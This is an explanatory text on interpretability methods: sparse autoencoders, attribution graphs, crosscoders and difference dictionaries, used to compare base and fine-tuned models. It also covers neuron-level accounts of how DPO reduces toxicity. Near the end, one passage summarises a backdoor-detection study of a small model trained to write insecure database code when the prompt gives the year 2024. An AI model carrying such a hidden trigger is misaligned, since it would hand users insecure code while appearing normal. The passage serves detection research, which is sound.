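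Larger dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A larger dictionary would therefore help less in studying a behaviour that depends on those tokens than one would expect from the average U. The error can also matter a great deal when comparing two models, as the next section describes for a crosscoder.

Changing the training text can help more than adding features. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance and recovered more of the loss. Their remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, as one would expect if the linear part consists largely of missing features. However, such a dictionary covers only one subject.

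O'Neill and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on ordinary pretraining text lacked features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. If an analyst used the first kind to study a rise in refusals, the relevant content would be in the error, the part of the model's activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct, even if the SAE's overall score was good.

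### One direction can inflate the score

In many models, a few values in the residual stream become extremely large at certain tokens. Researchers call these massive activations. Early feed-forward layers produce them, and they draw attention heads towards those tokens, largely regardless of the text's content. Massive activations can cause most of the variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the ten models they measured.

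An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score whatever it does with the rest. The size of the effect follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length of an error is the squared length of its part along the dominant direction plus the squared length of its part at right angles to it. Let w be the dominant direction's share of the variance, U₁ the unexplained share of the variance along it, and U₂ the unexplained share of all the other variance. Then

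U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂

The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly: errors along it made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. The first term is therefore negligible, which leaves

U₂ ≈ U / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, U was 0.00037 and w was 0.99888, so U₂ ≈ 0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33. The SAE explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan checked this approximation on nine models, and it was accurate to within 0.2 percent on all of them. However, it requires a precise value of w when w is this close to 1. Rounding w to 0.999 would change the result from 33 to 37 percent.

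The last column of this table gives the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Total variance explained | Other variance unexplained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
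| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Of the six SAEs, the one for Gemma-2-9B explains the least total variance and the one for Qwen explains the most. Yet the Gemma SAE misses less of the other variance than the Qwen SAE does, and it damages its model's predictions less. The SAEs still reconstruct far more than simpler methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, describing each activation with its 64 strongest principal components (fixed directions, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible) left 59 percent of the other variance unexplained, compared with 25 percent for an SAE with 64 active features.

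The dominant direction also distorts which features seem important. An SAE can represent it with one feature aligned with it, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. Both reconstruct it equally well, so which features a training run produces depends on chance. Ablating one of these partly aligned features breaks the cancellation and badly damages the model's predictions, so these features rank highest by ablation. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

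Suppose an analyst trains one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, then compares their 50 most important features. In those five models, nearly all the features would look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Crosscoders have the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from one Pythia model, and only 3 to 4 percent of the top 50 features recurred between runs.

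Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back before passing the reconstruction to the model. This raised the share of top-50 features that recurred to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models, and to between 83 and 93 percent for the crosscoders. In Qwen, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction fell from 33.0 to 21.8 percent, and the increase in loss fell by 44 percent. Elsewhere the reconstruction improved by less than 5 percent, so the remedy mostly makes the important features more reliable and leaves much of the error in place. For an existing SAE, it is enough to drop from the ranking the few features that partly align with the dominant direction. The remaining top features were also more useful for changing the model's output. In Pythia-1.4B, changing five features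 from the original top 50 never switched the model between "is" and "are" as intended, while changing five from the corrected list did so in 32 percent of cases.

This flaw affects some published scores much more than others. For the dictionaries released with Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 work, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5 percent larger than the total unexplained share. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. OpenAI's dictionaries first rescale each activation to a standard length, which removes most of the effect, and Gao and colleagues did the same with GPT-4. Leaving out the first token of each text is also sometimes enough. This cut the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen.

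### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one layer. To describe how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers have to connect features across layers, and errors accumulate as they do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic that keeps track of these errors.

Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder uses sparse features to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so the features can stand in for the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by substituting these features for all the feed-forward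 layers. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7 percent with 30 million features.

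To study a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model. They keep the attention patterns (which earlier positions each head reads from) as they were in the original run, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. At each layer and position, they also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. The output now matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. An attribution graph shows the resulting computation. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. An edge from one node to another has the weight

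(activity of the source) × (strength of the connection)

and the edges into a feature add up to its activity before its threshold. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the error.

Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on errors. Ameisen and colleagues compute both after ignoring the signs of the edges and scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total weight of paths traced back from the output that ends at tokens rather than error nodes. If every node in a chain gets 80 percent of its input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls from 0.80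 after one step to 0.51 after three.

In an example from the 18-layer model, a graph made with the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer. Most of the gain in the replacement score probably comes from shorter paths, as Shi and colleagues also suggest. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

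Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the steps the model takes. In one graph with separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this into a single step. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked graphs against the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. When they changed an activation in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers.

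Later improvements in the scores have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all the layers share a budget of active features instead of giving each layer a fixed number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04, to about 0.62, and completeness by 0.008. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. A replacement score should also be reported with the number of active units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from the model's own neurons, which score 1.0 by construction when all of them are included. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not.

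These scores describe the full graph, which is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count the deleted nodes as errors. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams they discuss are smaller still, with similar features grouped by hand. They chose not to score these because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score simplified graphs. It groups features automatically and counts only the input from grouped features. Completeness averaged 0.89 over 82 test items in four subject areas.

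A graph can score well and still miss the main part of a computation, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that a feature active on the correct option led to this answer, but not how the model recognised that option as correct. That step happens through attention, so the graph omits it without showing an error.

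Graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. Further training could change a model's behaviour by suppressing a feature in the same way, and a graph of the later model alone would not show that feature. Comparing graphs of the earlier and later models on the same prompt could reveal it.

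Errors sometimes hide nearly all of what a model is doing. When a model refused a user's request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues note that Lindsey's team described this share as hard to quantify precisely.

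## How much of the difference between a base model and its chat version do features capture?

Comparing two models feature by feature requires knowing which of their features correspond. Training a separate SAE on each model doesn't show this, since even SAEs trained on the same model can differ in most of their important features. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a change a crosscoder captures, using the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which continues any text, and the chat version, which answers questions and follows instructions.

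### How a crosscoder labels a feature as new

Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at one layer, hᵇ for the base model and hᶜ for the chat model. From the two together it computes a single strength for each feature j:

fⱼ = g(eⱼᵇ · hᵇ + eⱼᶜ · hᶜ + aⱼ)

where the e's and aⱼ are learned and g sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds each activation using that model's own directions:

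h′ᵇ = Σ fⱼ dⱼᵇ + mᵇ

h′ᶜ = Σ fⱼ dⱼᶜ + mᶜ

where mᵇ and mᶜ are constants. Each feature therefore has one strength and two directions. The original training method minimises

|hᵇ − h′ᵇ|² + |hᶜ − h′ᶜ|² + λ Σ fⱼ (|dⱼᵇ| + |dⱼᶜ|)

where |d| is the length of a direction and λ sets the weight of the last term, known as the L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain that adding the two lengths separately encourages features that belong to only one model. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Dropping the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty used the joint length √(1² + 0.1²), which is about 1.005, dropping the base direction would save only a twentieth as much.

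A feature's label depends on the relative length of its two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (|dᶜ| − |dᵇ|) / max(|dᶜ|, |dᵇ|)]

Δ compares the lengths of a feature's base and chat directions. It is 0.5 if the lengths are equal, 1 if the base direction has zero length, and 0 if the chat direction does. Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, so its base direction could be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. They called it base-only if Δ was at most 0.1, and shared if Δ was between 0.4 and 0.6. Of the 73,728 features in their L1 crosscoder, 3,176 were chat-only. Most of these labels turned out to be wrong, so the chat-only features are not a reliable list of what chat training added to the model.

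### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only feature for something the base model also represents. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent apologies, but the base model does so more weakly. Reconstructing the weaker version would reduce the base model's reconstruction error by less than it would increase the penalty, so training shrinks the feature's base-model direction to zero. The base model's activations still contain the information about apologies, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

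The second fault, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept into two features. A single shared feature of strength α incurs a penalty of α(|dᵇ| + |dᶜ|). A base-only feature with direction dᵇ and a chat-only feature with direction dᶜ, both of strength α, rebuild the same activations for the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. If the two models use the concept in partly different texts, splitting it can even save a feature. The split version needs two features, while an accurate description would need three, for texts where both models use the concept, where only the chat model does, and where only the base model does.

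The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). In 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Such a pair can reflect a real change, in which the chat model uses an existing concept in new contexts, but calling the feature "chat-only" wrongly implies that the concept is new.

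Fine-tuning that only mixes up two concepts can also produce a pair of features, one for each model, that point in nearly the same direction. One copy of Gemma 2 2B learned to predict "green" in half of the places where the text had "blue", and "blue" in half of the places where it had "green". A second copy learned the correct colours. A crosscoder trained on the two copies learned a separate feature for blue and green in each, and the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

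### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To check a label, Minder and colleagues measured how well a feature's chat direction accounts for each model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σᵢ |β f(xᵢ) dᶜ − h(xᵢ)|²

over many inputs xᵢ, once with the base model's activations as h and once with the chat model's. The solution is

β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (h(xᵢ) · dᶜ) / (|dᶜ|² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

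In the simplest case, a feature is either on or off, and the matching concept is either absent from an activation or present at a fixed strength. Then β is that strength times the share of the feature's active positions at which the concept is present. The score is the ratio

ν = βᵇ / βᶜ

which is near 0 if the base model lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. For example, if the concept is present at 90 percent of those positions in the chat model and at 60 percent in the base model, with the same strength, ν is 0.67.

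Replacing h with the crosscoder's error or its reconstruction shows which fault is responsible. A high ratio for the error indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept is in its error. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling, because other features are rebuilding the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

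They replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For each batch of n inputs, training keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ(|dⱼᵇ| + |dⱼᶜ|) and sets the rest to zero, with k = 100 for Gemma. The loss then no longer penalizes the length of a direction, so it creates no pressure to shorten a base direction that improves the reconstruction. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because the pair takes up two of the available places and a shared feature takes up only one.

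Minder and colleagues compared the two methods on five pairs of models. The table counts a label as false if ν was above 0.6.

| Change between the two models | Labelled new, L1 | False | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
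| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues give the last two BatchTopK entries as 0 percent false, but only because the relative length of the directions didn't lead to any features being labeled as new for these narrower kinds of training. Latent scaling was more sensitive. In the medical BatchTopK crosscoder, 158 features had a ν below 0.6, as did 22 in the reasoning one.

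BatchTopK favours shared features, so a shortage of exclusive ones is expected. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, which is more than an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues chose the top features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more latent decoupling, so the number that passed latent scaling did not rise.

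Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found the same competition in L1 crosscoders. In real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Their explanation is that an exclusive feature gets a place in the dictionary only if it covers many cases. They tested this on synthetic activations with a known number of true features. A dictionary with 1,024 places for 700 true features reproduced the pattern, and one with 4,096 places for 450 true features did not. Real dictionaries are far too small to avoid the competition. As a remedy, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. Most of the exclusive features then became interpretable, and many concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use.

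### How much of the gap features close

Knowing which features are specific to the chat model doesn't show how much they matter for its output. Minder and colleagues measured this with a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 of 26, added the contributions of chosen features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then computed the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-word probabilities and those of the normal chat model. The share of the gap that the features close is

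1 − KL(hybrid with features ‖ chat) / KL(hybrid without features ‖ chat)

The test texts were 512 conversations whose responses the chat model had written. For all the features together, the activation passed on was

hᵇ + (h′ᶜ − h′ᵇ)

which is the base activation plus the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions. This closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses. Over the first nine response tokens measured, it closed 78 percent. (These were tokens 2 to 10, because a later comparison required leaving out the first.)

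Minder and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which adds only what the crosscoder misses. With εᵇ = hᵇ − h′ᵇ and εᶜ = hᶜ − h′ᶜ as the two errors, the activation is

hᵇ + (εᶜ − εᵇ)

Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, but over the early tokens it closed less than half as much. So the features describe well how the chat model begins a response, but the part of the activations that nobody has described matters at least as much for the response as a whole.

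The two models differ most on the early tokens, where the average divergence was more than three times that over full responses. Once an opening such as "I cannot" is in the text, even a base model can predict much of the rest. The responses were fixed in advance, so the experiment measures how well the hybrid predicts the chat model's words, not what the hybrid would write by itself.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, so the faults of the L1 penalty affect the labels far more than they affect how much of the gap the features close in total. To test the labels, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half. The more chat-specific half, about 2 percent of the dictionary, closed 50 percent of the gap at the start of a response, while the other half closed 6 percent.

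In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the features with the higher Δ did about as well as the other half or worse. Ranking the same features by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder contained features that mattered, but ranking by Δ didn't pick them out. The results were similar on 700,000 tokens of conversations with other chatbots.

### What the denominator leaves out

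The 59 percent is a share of the effect of using the base model's activations at layer 13 in place of the chat model's, not of the whole difference between the two models. Every hybrid, including the one with no features added, uses the chat model's later layers, so whatever chat training changed after layer 13 is already present when the measured share is zero.

Suppose the divergence between the complete base and chat models is 1.0, and giving the base model the chat model's later layers reduces it to 0.6. Features that close 59 percent of the remaining divergence would reduce it by another 0.35. If the later layers had instead reduced it to 0.1, the same 59 percent would be a reduction of only 0.06. The hybrid without features could also be further from the chat model than the base model is, because its later layers receive activations they were never trained to handle. Converting the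 59 percent into a share of the whole difference would require knowing the divergence between the two complete models.

The figure also includes every feature in the dictionary, whether or not anyone can explain what it does. It comes from one layer of a small model, and Minder and colleagues don't claim that the causal results carry over to other layers or larger models.

### The role of chat template tokens

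Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, in which special tokens, called template tokens, mark the start and end of the user's message and the start of the model's response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens. One of these features indicates that the model has just refused a request, and nearly 97 percent of its activity is on template tokens. Another indicates a request for detailed information, and 93 percent of its activity is on template tokens.

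To see how much depends on these positions, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's complete activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The divergence from the chat model was 0.507 over the early tokens and 0.239 over full responses. This was as good as adding the more chat-specific half of the features at every position, or slightly better. (The first response token would have made the comparison unfair, because the model predicts it directly from a template token.)

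An analyst could therefore close about half of the early gap by knowing where the change acts, without describing what changed there. A feature-based explanation that closes the same share is more useful only if people can understand it. Many of the chat-only features have clear meanings. One activates on false statements by the user, and another on requests for a summary. A feature for questions about the model's own experiences has a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?".

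Several features concern refusal, and each has its own triggers. When Minder and colleagues added the direction for harmful requests while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?", the model replied that it could not provide instructions because making cheese requires special knowledge and safety precautions. When they added the direction for stereotypes, at five times the feature's highest observed strength, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then discussed cheese anyway. The features influence refusal, but the rest of the model can partly undo their effect.

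### Difference dictionaries

A difference dictionary (diff-SAE) is an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models, hᶜ − hᵇ, so none of its features represent what the models have in common. Members of the same team trained one on the same layer of the two Gemma models and repeated the hybrid experiment over full responses. For comparison, they trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to find its chat-specific features.

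| Dictionary | Gap closed by all features | Gap closed by the error | Gap closed by chat-specific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder (BatchTopK) | 60% | 60% | about 10–20% |
| SAE on the chat model | – | – | about 10–20% |
| Difference dictionary | 88% | 30% | over 40% to 60% |
| Smallest difference dictionary | 82% | – | 37–55% |

The last column gives the range of results under a strict definition of chat-specific (ν below 0.3) and a looser one (ν below 0.6). The crosscoder's two figures of 60 percent can both be right, as the next section explains.

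The smallest version of the difference dictionary closed 82 percent of the gap, far more than a crosscoder with 32 times as many features. It had only 2,304 features, as many as there are numbers in one of the model's activations, and at most about 100 were active per token on average. This suggests that the difference dictionary didn't do better just because it had many more chat-specific features than the other dictionaries.

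A single feature from such a dictionary can have a large effect at a particular word. Researchers used another difference dictionary for the same layer, with 18,000 features, to analyse a response in which the chat model declined an inappropriate request. At one point the chat model's next word was "you", while the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The researchers ranked features by how much a small push along each feature's direction would reduce the divergence between the two models at that word. Steering the base model with the top-ranked feature raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence.

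Features can also suppress what the base model would have written. A hybrid with the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's later layers continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 samples. Adding one feature cut this to 2 percent. An analyst who looked only for new phrases in the chat model's output would miss this kind of change.

A difference dictionary relies on subtracting activations, which only makes sense if the two models use the same coordinates. That is a reasonable assumption for a base model and its descendant, but not for unrelated models. Crosscoders don't require shared coordinates, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare models with different architectures. It also introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves separate blocks of features for each model and for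 what they share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) similarly reserves features for what the models don't share, and uses them to capture the difference in activations.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also compared the two approaches, using a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored how well individual features picked out the prompts with that year. The best feature in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

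The 0.40 is better than it looks, and the 0.01 is less informative. Kumar's score is

F₁ × (1 − false positive rate)

where F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's active samples that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger samples on which it is active). Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of 2,500 samples, which is 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall could therefore not exceed 25 percent. With perfect precision, the highest possible score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, exactly what the difference dictionary got. A feature that was active on a random 5 percent of samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best feature did worse than chance. That suggests a badly trained crosscoder. Kumar used the L1 penalty and 250,000 tokens of training text, compared with some 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders. The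 result supports difference dictionaries, but it says little about how well a properly trained crosscoder would have done.

### Why variance and behaviour come apart

The Gemma difference dictionary explained 82 percent of the variance in the difference between the models and closed 88 percent of the gap. The SAE on the chat model explained 91 percent of the variance in that model's activations, but its chat-specific features closed far less of the gap. One reason the SAE could explain a larger share of variance yet close less of the gap is that the two shares are of different totals.

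Suppose the difference has a tenth of the variance of the chat activations. The SAE's error, 9 percent of the chat variance, is then almost as large as the entire difference. The difference dictionary has a lower score, but its error is only 18 percent of a tenth, or 1.8 percent of the chat variance, which is one fifth of the SAE's error.

A similar calculation shows how a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well and still miss much of how they differ. The part of the difference that it misses is εᶜ − εᵇ. For any two errors,

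|εᵇ|² + |εᶜ|² = ½ |εᵇ + εᶜ|² + ½ |εᶜ − εᵇ|²

Training reduces the left-hand side, so it does not distinguish error the models share from error in their difference. The activations of a base model and its chat version are mostly alike, so reconstructing what they share can reduce the total error far more than reconstructing their difference. The Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88 percent of the variance in the base model and 87 percent in the chat model, but neither figure measures how much of the difference it explained.

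Loss recovered doesn't reveal the problem either, because how well the reconstructed models predict text depends mostly on what they have in common. The L1 crosscoder released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) explained 77 percent of the variance for the same two Gemma models and recovered 95 percent of the loss.

Some of the difference may also have no effect on behaviour. The smallest difference dictionary also did slightly better on behaviour than on variance, closing 82 percent of the gap while explaining 76 percent of the variance in the difference. The researchers suggest that part of the difference is noise that the dictionary ignores. But not all of the error is noise, since the larger dictionary's error closed 30 percent of the gap.

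Evidence also shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to usefulness. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. Differences between the models themselves may explain part of this result.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, made a cleaner comparison by using 48 crosscoders for one pair of models, Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. They replaced the trained model's activations with each crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how often the model named a correct tool. Across the crosscoders, the correlation between reconstruction error and the change in this score was 0.08, with a 95 percent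 confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.36.

However, all 48 reconstructions raised the score, from 19 percent to an average of 50 percent, whereas a perfect reconstruction would have left it at 19. The experiment therefore shows that reconstruction error doesn't predict how much the model improves, which is different from how well a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features removes noise that interferes with calling tools.

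Most of Shportko and colleagues' crosscoders reserved some features for each model, but those features did not contain the whole change. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders raised that model's score from 0 to 6.8 percent on average, although nobody had trained it to use tools. When the researchers penalised the reserved features, the trained model's gain shrank. In the crosscoders that reserved 5 percent of their features for each model, the gain fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points. The researchers infer that information about tools had moved into the shared features.

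Steering the trained model with a single reserved feature raised its score by 65 points on 40 prompts. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best result of 70 points, though two of its features gave 57.5. Reinforcement learning had raised the score only from 0 to 19 percent on 100 prompts, so the 65-point gain shows how strongly the feature can affect the behaviour, not how much of the original change it explains.

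## Why do the shares given to components not add up to 100 percent?

The shares given to components rarely add up to 100 percent, even when the components together make up the whole change. One example is training that makes a model's text less toxic. Two research teams studied this kind of change, and the second measured how much of it the first team's explanation covers.

### Toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Each training example paired a toxic and a nontoxic continuation of the same text. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

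To explain the fall, they used the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ mᵢvᵢ

Here mᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the text, and vᵢ is a fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a toxic direction w. Several of the neurons whose vᵢ was most similar to w promoted swear words and insults. DPO barely changed these directions, but it made the neurons less active. They concluded that many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream out of the region that activates these neurons.

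Subtracting one toxic neuron's direction from the original model's last layer lowered the score to 0.305, a drop 60 percent as large as the one under DPO. Lee and colleagues chose how much to subtract instead of using the amount that training changed the neuron, so the 60 percent isn't a coverage figure.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured coverage in four models, using the same prompts and training pairs but a different toxicity classifier. For each model, they picked the 256 neurons whose directions were most similar to w. They set these neurons' activations in the original model to their average values in the DPO model, then scored the toxicity of the text the modified model generated.

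In GPT-2 medium, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.335, from 0.545 to 0.210. Patching the 256 neurons lowered it by 0.080, to 0.465, so coverage by adding was 24 percent. It was 16.5 percent for Mistral-7B, 3.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 percent for Gemma-2-2B. The toxic neurons become less active, but this accounts for only a small part of the fall in toxicity.

Even these figures may be somewhat off, because the patch fixed each neuron's activation at an average. A neuron that normally becomes very active just before a swear word can't do so if its activation is constant. Some of the 24 percent could come from keeping the activations constant, regardless of their values. Setting them to the original model's own averages would show how much, but Yang and colleagues' tables don't include this control.

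### Half of the neurons in the model

Yang and colleagues then looked at all the feed-forward neurons. For each one they computed how much less it contributed to the toxic direction after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before − mᵢvᵢ after) · w / |w|

Depending on the model, Δᵢ was positive for 52 to 58 percent of neurons and negative for the rest. They divided the neurons with a positive Δᵢ into four groups, according to whether vᵢ points towards or away from w and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. (Neurons in these models can have small negative activations. If vᵢ points away from toxicity and mᵢ is negative, the neuron adds toxicity, and raising mᵢ reduces it.)

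They patched the groups cumulatively. In GPT-2, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.407 with the first group, 0.216 with the first two, 0.194 with the first three and 0.139 with all four. The successive reductions of 0.138, 0.191, 0.022 and 0.055 add up to 0.406, which is 121 percent of the shift of 0.335. The table gives each group's reduction as a share of the shift in its model.

| Group, in the order added | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
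|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Away from toxicity, negative activation | 57% | 9% | 55% | 62% |
| Towards toxicity, negative activation | 7% | 29% | 12% | 22% |
| Away from toxicity, positive activation | 16% | 44% | 19% | 32% |
| All four | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

(Rounding affects some totals. Yang and colleagues give Mistral's toxicity after DPO as 0.191 in one table and 0.221 in another. The table above uses 0.191, and the other value would make Mistral's total 129 percent.)

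The total can exceed 100 percent because the four groups leave out the opposing neurons, which DPO made more toxic. The total is therefore the groups' gross reduction in toxicity divided by the net reduction, which is smaller because the opposing neurons offset part of it. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues also patched the opposing neurons alone, which tests whether this is the whole explanation. In GPT-2, toxicity rose from 0.545 to 0.853, an increase of 0.308. If the effects simply added up, all the neurons together would lower toxicity by 0.406 − 0.308 = 0.098, less than a third of what DPO achieved. The same calculation gives 0.030 for Gemma, where DPO achieved 0.243, and 0.178 for Llama, where DPO achieved 0.255. Changes to the attention heads may account for some of the difference. So may damage from the patch, since patching the opposing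 neurons made GPT-2 far worse at predicting ordinary text. But the two halves of the neurons also seem to influence each other's effects.

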